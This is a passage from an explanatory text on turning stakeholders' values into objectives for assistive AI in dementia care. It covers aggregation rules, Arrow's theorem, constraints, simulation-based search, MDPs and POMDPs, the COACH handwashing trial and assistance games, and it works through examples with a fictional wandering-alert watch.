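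Critics have also attacked the premises. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the first fails to account for fairness. Suppose a nurse can reach only one of two lost residents, and helping either would do equal good. Under expected utility theory, tossing a coin is no better than always favouring the same resident, yet many people would think it fairer. The third premise is doubtful when people have mistaken beliefs. A resident who wrongly believes that he never gets lost may see no benefit in a watch. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that respecting people's tastes does not require deferring to their factual beliefs in this way.

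Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that a utility function inferred from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being, so the sum of such utilities may not measure total well-being. Greaves replies that the word "well-being" probably had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, in which case Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. Even if she is right, someone still has to put Mr. Alois's scores and another resident's on a common scale for the watch.

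Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Francis Edgeworth's notion of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the unit is the smallest improvement a person can notice, different people's scores become comparable. This unit would be hard to apply in a home where some residents can no longer report what they notice.

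### Sum, product and the worst-off person

Two other rules are common. The *Nash product*, named after John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies people's scores. The *maximin rule* chooses the strategy under which the worst-off person does best. Suppose that Mr. Alois does not want anyone to know when he is lost, that another fictional resident, Mrs. Berg, welcomes an early call to a nurse, and that both watches must have the same setting:

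| Setting | Mr. Alois | Mrs. Berg | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hints | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Three hints | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| Two hints | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Maximising the sum gives five hints, maximising the product gives three, and maximin gives two. Going from five hints to three, Mr. Alois loses 3 points and Mrs. Berg gains only 2, so the sum falls. But his score falls by 30% and hers doubles, so the product rises. Maximin ignores Mr. Alois's loss as long as he doesn't become the worst off. The usual objection to maximin is that it would choose $(5, 5)$ even over $(100, 4.9)$.

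The rules also need different information about the scores. If Mrs. Berg's scores were three times as large, the sum would favour two hints and maximin three, but the product would still favour three. Changing the unit of her scores doesn't affect which option has the highest product, because it multiplies every product by the same number. Changing where zero is can affect it. If the home counts only what Mrs. Berg gains compared with a five-hint watch, her scores become 0, 2 and 3, and the products are 0, 14 and 15, so two hints win. The sum would still favour the same option as before, since subtracting the same number from all her scores lowers every total equally.

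All three rules belong to one family. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, propose that a firm give an AI manager an objective covering shareholders, employees, consumers and society. They use a function with constant elasticity of substitution, which one can write as

$$U = \left(\sum_i a_i\, u_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,\ \rho \leq 1.$$

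The weight $a_i$ sets how much group $i$ counts, and $\rho$ sets how easily one group's gain makes up for another's loss. At $\rho = 1$ the function is a weighted sum. It approaches a product as $\rho$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $\rho$ approaches $-\infty$. The same function can combine several values. With equal weights, it selects the $(0.45, 0.45)$ compromise whenever $\rho$ is below about 0.87, so a small departure from a plain sum is enough to select it.

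In Foster and Rawski's framework, the organisation sets these weights to reflect its own priorities. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, warn that an objective can then serve only some of the people it affects. In their example, a company's board may put dividends first when deciding how to use earnings, but may spend more on pay if it includes union representatives. Likewise, if a nursing home's operator sets the weights alone, the watch may save staff time even when that is worse for residents, and its strategy would still be optimal under those weights.

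### Arrow's theorem

It might seem simpler to ask everyone to rank the settings and combine the rankings. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem sets a limit on this. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one complete and consistent group ranking. If there are at least three options and at least two people, no such rule meets all three of the following conditions:

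- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Combining people's rankings by majority vote can leave no best setting. Suppose a resident ranks zero hints first, then three, then five. A nurse ranks three first, then five, then zero. The home's manager ranks five first, then zero, then three. Two of them prefer zero to three, two prefer three to five, and two prefer five to zero, so every setting loses to another by two votes to one.

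Shaukat and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem as a reason why a shared preference structure may not exist. The theorem shows that no rule of this kind works for every group, but a particular group may still have a shared structure. The manager in the example has odd preferences, because someone whose favourite is five hints would normally prefer three to zero. If everyone has a favourite number and likes settings less the further they are from it in either direction, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking, with the middle favourite at the top. However, this generally fails when people have to choose the number of hints and the pause between them at the same time.

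Using scores is another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The rules his theorem covers use only rankings, so they can't take into account that the resident dreads being lost alone while the manager barely minds which setting wins. If scores measure how strong preferences are, in units that are comparable between people, then adding them up meets suitably adapted versions of all Arrow's conditions. Without comparable units, changing one person's unit would again change the result, as it did when Mrs. Berg's scores tripled. Ethical compliance quantification (ECQ) produces numbers, but it can't guarantee that ten points mean the same for one resident as for another.

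### A separate strategy for each resident

Aggregation is unnecessary if each resident can have their own setting. In the example, Mr. Alois could get five hints and Mrs. Berg two, for scores of 10 and 5. This is at least as good for each of them as any shared setting, so it is optimal under the sum, the product and maximin, and nobody has to compare the two residents' scores.

This solution seems to suit the split that Schicktanz and colleagues found among people with dementia, between those who wanted no alerts to others and those who accepted tracking to relieve their carers. Advance instructions could help assign people to a setting. Most participants in the interviews by Wangmo and colleagues favoured using advance directives for assistive technology, and one suggested that a healthy person could state in a living will whether they would want to be found if they got lost. Participants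 also noted that a person might later revoke their consent, or simply show distress.

Separate settings work only if one resident's setting doesn't affect another resident. In the simulation by Shaukat and colleagues, five residents share three nurses. Suppose only one nurse is on duty one evening, Mrs. Berg gets lost three times an hour, and helping her takes the nurse ten minutes. If her watch calls the nurse at once, she keeps the nurse busy half the time. If the watch first tries five hints that each have a 0.2 chance of working, only about a third of the episodes need the nurse, and she keeps the nurse busy about 16% of the time. Another resident who needs help at a random moment is therefore three times as likely to find the nurse occupied if the watch calls at once, as Mrs. Berg prefers.

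Each person's score now depends on everybody's settings, so designers must again weigh one resident against another. They can reduce this conflict but not remove it, for example by employing more nurses or calling one who is not already guiding someone. Some preferences also directly concern other people's watches. Schicktanz and colleagues report that people who accepted tracking for themselves would also consent to the tracking of others. If one of them not only consented to Mr. Alois being tracked but wanted it, for the carers' sake, no setting on her own watch could satisfy that wish.

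### Several people with private objectives

In a *multi-principal assistance game*, one system assists several people. At the start, each person knows their own objective, but the system knows none of them. The system has to infer the objectives as well as combine them, which gives people a reason to exaggerate.

If the system adds up reported scores, Mrs. Berg can move the shared setting from five hints to two by tripling her true scores, which raises her real score from 2 to 5. Under the Nash product, multiplying her scores would gain her nothing, but subtracting 2 points from each, so that five hints score zero, would move the setting from three hints to two. Inferring objectives from what people do can give them more to lose by exaggerating, since Mrs. Berg might have to ignore hints that would have helped her. With residents who have dementia, however, it may be hard to tell exaggeration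 from confusion.

### Values as constraints

A weighted sum lets every value be traded against the others. One can instead treat a value as a constraint, so that the optimiser chooses only among strategies that satisfy it. The home might free as much of the nurses' time as possible, subject to residents spending no more than 8 minutes a day lost and alone. Constraints can also select compromises that weighted sums miss. If autonomy must be at least 0.4, the safest strategy among $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.45, 0.45)$ is the third.

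Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint gives no reason to do better than the constraint requires. A developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats will tend to build exactly that number. The optimiser would likewise keep a resident waiting the full 8 minutes to save a nurse a few seconds, even if another strategy would halve the wait.

Making a value the only objective has the opposite problem, because the system then ignores every other value. Laufer and colleagues note that if safety were truly a car maker's highest aim, its cars would stay parked. A watch optimised only for safety would call a nurse at every sign of trouble, and a system that could also lock doors might keep residents in their rooms.

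It therefore matters a great deal which value is the objective and which is the constraint. Laufer and colleagues compare private transport companies that maximise profit while meeting a contract's requirements for access with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements consider access and money, but they can lead to very different services. A care home could minimise staff time subject to a safety standard, or do the best it can for residents with the staff it has.

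A constraint also needs a precise scope. An average limit of 8 minutes a day across five residents would allow one to be lost for 40 minutes a day while the others are never lost. A limit for each resident prevents this, but a limit on every episode may be impossible to meet. With the 0.2 chance of detection per time step that Shaukat and colleagues used in some runs, a lost resident has about an 11% chance of going undetected for ten steps, whatever the number of hints. The home would have to limit how often long delays happen instead, and choosing that limit is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

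Constraints fit best where a person has a claim that others shouldn't be able to outweigh. If Mr. Alois refuses to have anyone informed, a weighted sum would override his refusal once the gain elsewhere was large enough, but a constraint would not. However, a constraint without exceptions would leave him lost all night, so he might accept one that protects his privacy for only the first half hour. Schicktanz and colleagues add that the law, including liability rules, may limit how freely stakeholders can choose between values, so some constraints will come from outside the home.

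### Values that resist a common scale

All these methods assume that there is a right exchange rate, or at least an acceptable one. The small-improvement argument challenges this assumption. The daughter had difficulty comparing two afternoons, and the argument extends that difficulty to whole strategies. Let $S$ be the strategy of calling a nurse at once and $T$ that of waiting for five hints. Let $S^+$ be like $S$, except that the nurse arrives ten seconds sooner.

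1. Neither $S$ nor $T$ is better than the other.
2. $S^+$ is better than $S$.
3. $S^+$ is not better than $T$.
4. If $S$ and $T$ were equally good, anything better than $S$ would be better than $T$.

The last three premises imply that $S$ and $T$ are not equally good. By the first premise, neither is better than the other, so no single score can represent how they compare.

The second premise is hard to deny, since the faster arrival is an improvement and nothing else changes. The fourth is only that equally good things compare in the same way with everything else. Most critics therefore question the first and third. One reply is that $S$ may be slightly better or worse than $T$, and people mistake their ignorance of which for a fact about values. This is plausible when the consequences are unclear, but less convincing when someone knows exactly what each strategy would bring and still can't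 rank them.

Another reply appeals to vagueness. There may be no definite answer to whether $S$ is better than $T$, just as there may be none to whether a man with some hair left is bald. The first and third premises would then be neither clearly true nor clearly false. The philosopher Ruth Chang instead accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that $S$ and $T$ are incomparable. On her view they are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies her idea to the design of AI systems. Chang wrote about a single person's choices, and the paper extends her idea to stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, which makes such choices political.

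A more practical objection is that gaps in a ranking can lead to losses. Suppose a home starts with $S^+$, switches to $T$ because $T$ is no worse, and later switches to $S$ because $S$ is no worse than $T$. It ends up with a strategy that is plainly worse than $S^+$. It can avoid this by never switching to a strategy worse than one it has already given up, but then it has to keep track of its earlier choices.

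Optimisation can accommodate such gaps by using a range of weights. Suppose $S$ scores 0.90 for safety and 0.30 for autonomy, $T$ scores the reverse, and people regard any weight on safety between 0.4 and 0.6 as reasonable, with the rest on autonomy. $S$ beats $T$ only if the weight on safety is above 0.5. $S^+$, which is the same as $S$ but scores 0.91 for safety, beats $S$ at every weight in the range but beats $T$ only above about 0.496. This reproduces all the judgements in the argument. However, the optimiser may return several strategies instead of one, and someone then has to choose between them.

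What they should do next depends on which reply is right. If people don't know the true exchange rate, more interviews or experience with the watch may narrow the range. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty from *normative indeterminacy*, where there is no prior standard or consensus to discover. In that case, more data about residents would not produce a weight, and the people affected would have to settle on one through deliberation and be able to object to it later.

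## Searching for the best strategy once the objective is fixed

Once designers have settled on a single objective, finding the best strategy is a matter of computation. The amount of computation depends on the number of strategies, whether a formula gives their expected scores, and how much the system can observe. Designers can find the best of the watch's six settings with pencil and paper if they drastically simplify their model of the nursing home.

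### A constructed example

Suppose each hint takes one minute and works with probability $p$, whatever happened before. After $n$ failed hints, a nurse arrives immediately and guides the resident for five minutes. Each minute the resident is lost and unguided counts as much as $w$ minutes of a nurse's time. The designers want to minimise the expected sum of nurse time and weighted lost time per episode, measured in nurse-minutes.

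Write $q = 1 - p$ for the chance that a hint fails. If $n$ is at least 1, the watch always gives the first hint. It gives a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$, and so on, so the expected number of hints is $1 + q + \dots + q^{n-1} = (1 - q^n)/p$. All $n$ hints fail with probability $q^n$, and only then does the nurse spend her five minutes. The expected cost is therefore

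$$C(n) = \frac{w(1 - q^n)}{p} + 5q^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the value that Shaukat and colleagues used, and an invented weight of $w = 0.9$, the costs are:

| Hints before calling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.82 | 4.76 | 4.70 | 4.66 |

Five hints is the best of the six settings, about 7% cheaper than calling a nurse at once. Rearranging the formula shows why the costs fall steadily:

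$$C(n) = \frac{w}{p} + q^n\left(5 - \frac{w}{p}\right).$$

Only $q^n$ depends on the number of hints, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. If $w/p$ is less than 5, every further hint lowers the cost, so the largest available $n$ is best. If $w/p$ is more than 5, every hint raises the cost, so the watch should call at once. If $w/p$ equals 5, all settings tie. Three hints can therefore never be better than both calling at once and giving as many hints as possible.

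The reason is that a failed hint leaves the resident exactly where he was. One more hint costs $w$ and has a chance $p$ of saving five minutes of a nurse's time, so it is worth giving if $w < 5p$. That comparison comes out the same after four failures as after none. (Here the break-even weight is 1, so the chosen weight of 0.9 is not far from reversing the answer.)

An intermediate number of hints can be best only if something changes from one hint to the next. If Mr. Alois became more frightened the longer he was lost, so that his first minute carried a penalty of 0.7, his second 0.9 and his third 1.1, then two hints would be worth giving and the third would not.

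### Estimating scores by simulation

In the simulated nursing home, the resident may wander further from the nurses' station between hints, which gives the nurse a longer walk, or he may come across a landmark and recover without help. The nearest nurse may also be busy with someone else, partly because of how the other residents' watches are set. Nobody has a formula for the combined effect, so designers run the simulation many times under each setting and compare the averages.

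An average over a limited number of runs only estimates the true average. The typical size of its error, called the *standard error*, is the standard deviation of a single run divided by the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

We know the right answer in the constructed example, so we can use it to work out how many runs this can take. With five hints, an episode's cost is between 0.9 and 4.5 if a hint works and 9.5 if none does, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.5. Averaging 100 simulated episodes leaves a standard error of 0.35, slightly larger than the true difference of 0.34 between five hints and none. Such a simulation would have about a one in six chance of ranking the wrong setting first. About 440 episodes are needed to make the difference twice the standard error. Distinguishing five hints from four equally reliably would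 take about 56,000 episodes of each, since their average costs differ by only 0.04.

*Common random numbers* reduce this burden. Designers simulate both settings with the same random events. For example, the same resident gets lost at the same moment, and the third hint either works under both settings or fails under both. The four-hint and five-hint settings then give different results only in the 41% of episodes in which the first four hints fail, so chance affects the comparison much less. About 3,900 pairs of episodes are now enough, where separate simulation needed 56,000.

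The technique needs care in a larger program. If one setting uses an extra random number for an extra hint, every later event may draw different numbers in the two runs. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each source of chance, such as the onset of disorientation or the success of hints, its own sequence of random numbers.

*Ranking and selection* procedures are statistical methods for deciding how many runs to give each strategy. In a common version, designers first state the smallest difference they care about and the probability, such as 95%, with which they want to find the best strategy when it leads by at least that much. The procedure runs every strategy a moderate number of times, drops those that are clearly worse and uses the remaining runs to compare those that are still close. Designers who didn't mind losing 0.05 nurse-minutes per episode would never need to determine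 whether four hints or five was better.

The winning strategy needs a new score from a fresh set of runs, because the search tends to select strategies that scored well partly by chance. If six settings were equally good and each estimated cost had an independent standard error of 0.35, the lowest of the six estimates would on average be about 0.44 too low.

Schicktanz and colleagues plotted 1,809 runs, or about 226 for each of the six settings and two comparison conditions if divided evenly. That was enough to show that safety falls and nurses' free time rises as the watch waits longer. Choosing between neighbouring settings can take far more runs. However, the numbers in the constructed example do not carry over directly, because each run in the study covers more than one episode.

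### Lists too long to try one by one

Scoring every strategy is feasible for six settings but soon becomes impossible as the number of strategies grows. If the watch could use a different number of hints in each of ten areas of the home, there would be $6^{10}$ strategies, or about 60 million. Designers then need a method that finds good strategies by trying only a small fraction of the total.

A *genetic algorithm* is one such method. It starts with a varied collection of candidates, scores them, keeps the better ones, and makes new candidates by recombining their parts and changing a few at random. After many rounds, the collection usually contains much better candidates than it started with. The algorithm may still settle on a *local optimum*, a candidate that scores higher than all similar ones but isn't the best overall.

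Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a genetic algorithm to search over measures against harms from generative AI in the media. Members of the public had proposed the measures, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI or having schools teach digital literacy. For political manipulation there were 31, and since any combination was allowed, the search covered $2^{31}$ possibilities, just over two billion. Each combination $P'$ received the score

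$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D,$$

where $M$ is the reduction in harm, $C$ the cost and $D$ the public's support.

To estimate $M$, the researchers had a language model rewrite three short stories about manipulation as if the chosen measures were in force. A model fitted to ratings by members of the public then scored how severe and widespread the harm was in each version. The researchers rated the cost of each measure themselves, with only moderate agreement. For $D$, members of the public rated how much priority each measure deserved and how far they agreed with it.

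With equal weights, the algorithm selected only a few cheap and popular measures. With more weight on reducing harm, it selected a large and varied set. The weights strongly influenced the result, as they do for the watch, and Barnett and colleagues suggest using the different results as a starting point for deliberation. They also say that "optima" is meant mathematically, not normatively, and that $M$ measures perceived reductions in harm, not actual ones. The search would therefore favour a measure that made the stories sound better even if it had no effect in the real world.

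The same approach can apply to *norms*, which are rules that limit what people and machines may do without choosing their actions for them. In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza treat norms as one instrument for aligning a whole system with values, alongside the actions the system makes possible, the information it supplies, and agents that enforce its rules or offer support. Their main example is a city's traffic system, in which human drivers and self-driving cars make their own decisions. Stakeholders agree on values such as safety, translate them into observable features such as the number and severity of accidents, and attach scoring functions and targets to those features. They can then measure how well the system meets the targets under a given set of rules.

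A nursing home could also search for norms this way. One candidate might require a nurse to answer a call within two minutes unless she is already guiding someone, and the search could vary the number of minutes. Formally, this is the same problem as choosing the number of hints, with norms in place of settings. But the behaviour model has to predict how nurses would respond to each norm, including whether they would obey it. This is difficult because Noriega and Plaza assume that the system cannot observe how participants make their decisions. A norm that scores best when simulated nurses always obey it could do badly with real nurses who are short of time.

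### Strategies that respond to events

Neither trying every strategy nor a genetic algorithm makes use of the fact that an assistive system acts step by step. Boger, Poupart and colleagues (2005), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, argue that fitting help to a person's needs and preferences requires a model of decisions in sequence. The standard one is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of:

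- a set of states, such as "lost near the front door after two failed hints";
- a set of actions, such as giving a hint or calling a nurse;
- the probability $\Pr(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is negative if the step is costly;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones.

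"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. If the past matters, the state description has to include it.

A strategy now assigns an action to every state. To find the best one, write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected total of discounted rewards obtainable from state $s$ onwards. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right].$$

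In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. One can solve the equation by starting with rough values, substituting them into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeating until the values stop changing.

The constructed example shows how this works, except that it minimises costs instead of maximising rewards and has no discounting. Let $V_k$ be the lowest expected cost when the watch may give at most $k$ more hints. With none left it must call a nurse, so $V_0 = 5$. With one left, it can call a nurse at a cost of 5 or give a hint at an expected cost of $0.9 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.9$, so $V_1 = 4.9$. With two left, the expected cost of giving a hint is $0.9 + 0.8 \times 4.9 = 4.82$. Continuing this way reproduces the table's numbers, ending with 4.66 for five hints.

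Without the limit on hints, the cost falls to 4.5 and the best strategy is never to call a nurse. Hardly anyone would accept this for a real resident, who would have about a 1% chance of still being lost after twenty hints. The calculation is correct, but it uses an objective in which the twentieth minute a resident spends alone is no worse than the first.

The Bellman equation makes the search much smaller by comparing actions in each state instead of whole strategies. Suppose the watch distinguishes ten areas and counts failed hints from zero to five, which gives 60 states, and in each state it can either give a hint or call. There are $2^{60}$ possible strategies, more than a billion billion, but each pass through the equation compares only 120 options.

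The search also finds rules that vary the number of hints with the situation. Suppose half of all episodes happen near the front door, where danger raises the penalty for a minute alone to 2, and the rest happen in a quiet corridor, where it stays at 0.9. The best single setting for both places is to call at once, which gives an average penalty of 5. Calling at once near the door and allowing five hints in the corridor lowers the average to 4.83.

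This method requires an objective that is a sum of rewards from each step, and some value models don't provide one. For example, a model might square the share of the day a resident is unsafe, so that one very bad day counts more than several slightly bad ones. The penalty for an unsafe minute then depends on how many there have already been. Designers can add that running total to the state, but a total with 100 possible values multiplies the number of states by 100. The Nash product of two residents' average scores is harder still to handle, because no sum of rewards over the steps of a run equals a product of averages over many runs. For such objectives, designers may have to return to the slower methods that score whole strategies.

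### When the system cannot see the state

An MDP assumes that the system always knows what state it is in. The watch doesn't, since it can only infer from a resident's movements whether he is lost or taking a stroll. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, allows for this. It adds a set of observations and the probability $\Pr(o \mid s)$ of making observation $o$ in state $s$. In place of the true state, the system keeps a *belief* $b$, which assigns a probability to every state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

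$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s') \sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief, the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the prediction gives Mr. Alois a 30% chance of being lost. The sensor raises a flag half the time when a resident is lost and 10% of the time when he isn't. If it raises one, the probability that he is lost becomes $0.15/(0.15 + 0.07)$, or about 68%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 19%. The best response may then be to do nothing for another minute and see whether a second flag follows. The method can work out the value of waiting for information because beliefs take the place of states in the Bellman equation:

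$$V^*(b) = \max_a \left[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b^{a,o}) \right],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief that results from action $a$ and observation $o$.

The equation looks much the same as before but is far harder to solve, because there are infinitely many beliefs. For a fixed number of steps, one can in principle avoid this difficulty by comparing complete plans, each of which specifies an action for now and how to continue after each possible observation. A plan's expected value is the average of its values in the individual states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The best achievable value at any belief is the highest expected value of any plan there.

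The search is difficult because the number of plans grows rapidly with the number of steps. With $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ observations and $N$ plans for the remaining steps, adding a step gives $|A| \times N^{|O|}$ plans. Even with two actions and two observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and just over two billion for five. Exact methods discard plans that are not the best at any belief, but the number left often still grows exponentially with the number of steps, so these methods are practical only for small problems.

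*Point-based* methods keep the calculation manageable by planning for a sample of beliefs that the system is likely to reach. They store the best plan found so far for each sampled belief and reuse these plans for nearby beliefs. A cruder approximation is to treat the most likely state as certain. This reduces the problem to an MDP, but the system then has no reason to wait for more information.

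### COACH as an optimisation problem

The handwashing system COACH uses such an approximation in dementia care. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a camera above the sink that tracks the user's hands and the towel. The system uses these positions to update its estimates of which steps the person has completed and of their state of mind. The previous version used an MDP, which could not represent hidden characteristics such as how responsive someone is to prompts.

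Each of the POMDP's 207,360 states combines the condition of the hands and the tap with what the user is doing, how impaired and aware they are, and what kind of prompt they respond to. The model has 198 possible observations and 25 actions: doing nothing, calling a caregiver, and giving various prompts at three levels of detail. The least detailed prompt is a short spoken instruction, and the most detailed adds a video demonstration.

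Like the watch, COACH must choose between trying again and fetching a person, but it has no fixed number of attempts. In one session, a woman rinsed her hands and began drying them without having used soap. After 31 seconds the system gave a brief spoken prompt, which she ignored. Her lack of response made it more likely that she needed a more detailed prompt, so the system showed a video. When she ignored that too, it called a caregiver, a little over a minute into the session. In a demonstration with an actor on a University of Waterloo project page, the system switches to video for the rest of the session after an audio prompt fails.

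Hoey and colleagues set the rewards by hand. Finishing the task earns a large reward. Each prompt carries a penalty, which rises with its level of detail because detailed instructions can make people feel less independent. The penalty is also larger if the user is aware of what they are doing, or if the prompt is the second in a row. Calling a caregiver is heavily penalised if the user is aware or responsive. The system's engineers, not the users whose feelings of independence the penalties were supposed to represent, made these judgements about autonomy and annoyance. Hoey and colleagues acknowledge that the reward function should be carefully elicited from carers and users, and they call specifying or learning it a major challenge.

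The problem was far too large to solve exactly. With 25 actions and 198 observations, even the number of possible two-step plans has 279 digits. The researchers instead ran a point-based method for 42 hours. It merged states with nearly equal values, ignored very unlikely observations and kept at most 150 of the linear functions that represent plans.

They then compared the resulting strategy with simpler ones in simulation, averaging over different types of user:

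| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Optimised with the POMDP | 4.8 ± 0.6 |
| Hand-written thresholds | 4.6 ± 1.0 |
| Acting on the most likely state | 2.9 ± 2.4 |
| Never intervening | 0.5 ± 2.1 |
| Always calling a caregiver | −105 ± 13 |
| Knowing the true state (upper bound) | 7.9 ± 0.8 |

Among the strategies that had to infer the user's state, the optimised one had the highest average, but it was not significantly better than the hand-written thresholds or acting on the most likely state. The thresholds used the same beliefs, so the difference between the two comes from optimisation, which added little on average. The difference was larger for simulated users who were severely impaired, never aware and unresponsive to every prompt, for whom the optimised strategy earned 3.8 and the thresholds −1.1. The thresholds did slightly better for mildly impaired and aware users.

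The score of −105 for always calling a caregiver follows from the penalties the engineers chose. A family that welcomed human help might have set them differently, and the optimiser would then have returned a different strategy.

### The COACH trial

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of the system in a long-term care facility in Toronto. Six residents completed the study, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. They washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks. A caregiver helped them as usual for two weeks, and COACH took over for the next two. The researchers then repeated both phases to see whether any improvement disappeared when they removed the system. During the COACH phases, the caregiver watched discreetly from the hallway and came in if the system called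 her or she thought a resident needed her.

The researchers counted how many of five steps each resident completed without the caregiver's help, and how often the caregiver had to interact with them:

| Resident | Steps without COACH | Steps with COACH | Interactions without COACH | Interactions with COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (severe dementia) | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |
| S3 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
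| S4 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| S5 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| S6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| S8 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |

Among the five with moderate dementia, the number of steps rose by 11% on average. Interactions with the caregiver fell by 60% according to the paper's abstract and 66% according to its results. S4 and S5 accounted for more than nine-tenths of that fall. S3 and S6 had hardly needed help to begin with. S8 regularly left out the soap and ignored the system's prompts to use it, responding only when a human told her to. The paper nevertheless lists her as completing all five steps independently, which is hard to reconcile with almost two caregiver interactions per session. Mihailidis and colleagues say the sample was too small for significant conclusions about how widely the system would work.

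Their measure of independence also resembles the autonomy formula for the watch, because it counts only human help as a loss. A resident who followed a string of instructions from a loudspeaker could still be scored as fully independent. The reward function, by contrast, penalised every prompt.

The system gave 299 prompts, of which 147 were needed and 152 were false alarms. Residents ignored 253 of the prompts, and only 30 of the needed ones led the resident to complete the step. The system was much better at staying silent, which it did correctly 433 times, and it missed only 18 errors.

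Schicktanz's group described reactions to COACH as fear and anger, but the only COACH trial they cite, published by Mihailidis and colleagues in 2008, does not report fear. False alarms sometimes irritated, confused or frustrated participants. One of them, S6, would often ask what she had done and then tell the machine to "Shut up". According to Mihailidis and colleagues, the errors did not seem to upset people significantly, although they probably made people perform worse. The researchers also withdrew a participant whose aggressive behaviour worried them, but they do not attribute the behaviour to the system. The trial is therefore good evidence that a prototype can annoy people, but weaker evidence that prototypes frighten them than the remark about fear and anger suggests.

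The strategy did fairly well by the objective's own standard. Hoey and colleagues had a human rater judge each resident's actual state from video, then calculated the rewards. The average was 3.74, nearly 80% of the 4.8 earned in simulation, though rewards ranged from 0.51 for one resident to 11.77 for another. Because the calculation used the engineers' reward function, a high score could not show that the function reflected what residents cared about.

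Many of the false alarms would have happened however good the search was. Of the 152, 107 were prompts to use soap, and 59 of these came after the resident had already finished. The designers had deliberately let the system's belief that the hands were clean fade over time, so that it could recover if it had wrongly concluded that the task was complete. When someone dried their hands slowly, the belief drifted back to "not washed". The expected benefit of another soap prompt then outweighed its penalty under the objective, even if the prompt irritated someone whose hands were already clean.

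## Assisting a person whose goals the system must infer

COACH's engineers fixed the penalties for prompts in advance, and residents' complaints could not change them. Alignment researchers have studied systems that instead start without a settled objective and infer one from what the person does. Their standard model of such systems is the *assistance game*.

### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version of this problem, the *hidden-goal MDP*. In this Markov decision process, the person's goal is a part of the state that the assistant cannot observe, and the person is treated as part of the assistant's environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person as a second player, who may change her behaviour to make her goal easier to infer.

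Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two faults in using this method alone. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that she wants coffee, but a robot that then pursues coffee for itself is no use to her. Second, the method assumes that people act efficiently, but someone showing a robot how to make coffee may work slowly and point things out along the way.

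An assistance game has the states $S$ and discount factor $\gamma$ of a Markov decision process, together with:

- a set of actions for the person, $A^H$, and another for the system, $A^R$;
- the probability $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ of moving to state $s'$ after both have acted in state $s$;
- a set $\Theta$ of goal parameters, where each $\theta$ describes one thing the person might want;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players share;
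- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, which gives the probability of each starting state and goal.

The interaction starts with a state and a goal drawn at random from the prior. Only the person learns the goal. At every step, the person and the system both see the current state, act, and receive the same reward. The system therefore does better if it finds out what the person wants, and the person does better if she makes it clear. Nobody has to program either behaviour as a separate aim.

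### Why the best response is a POMDP

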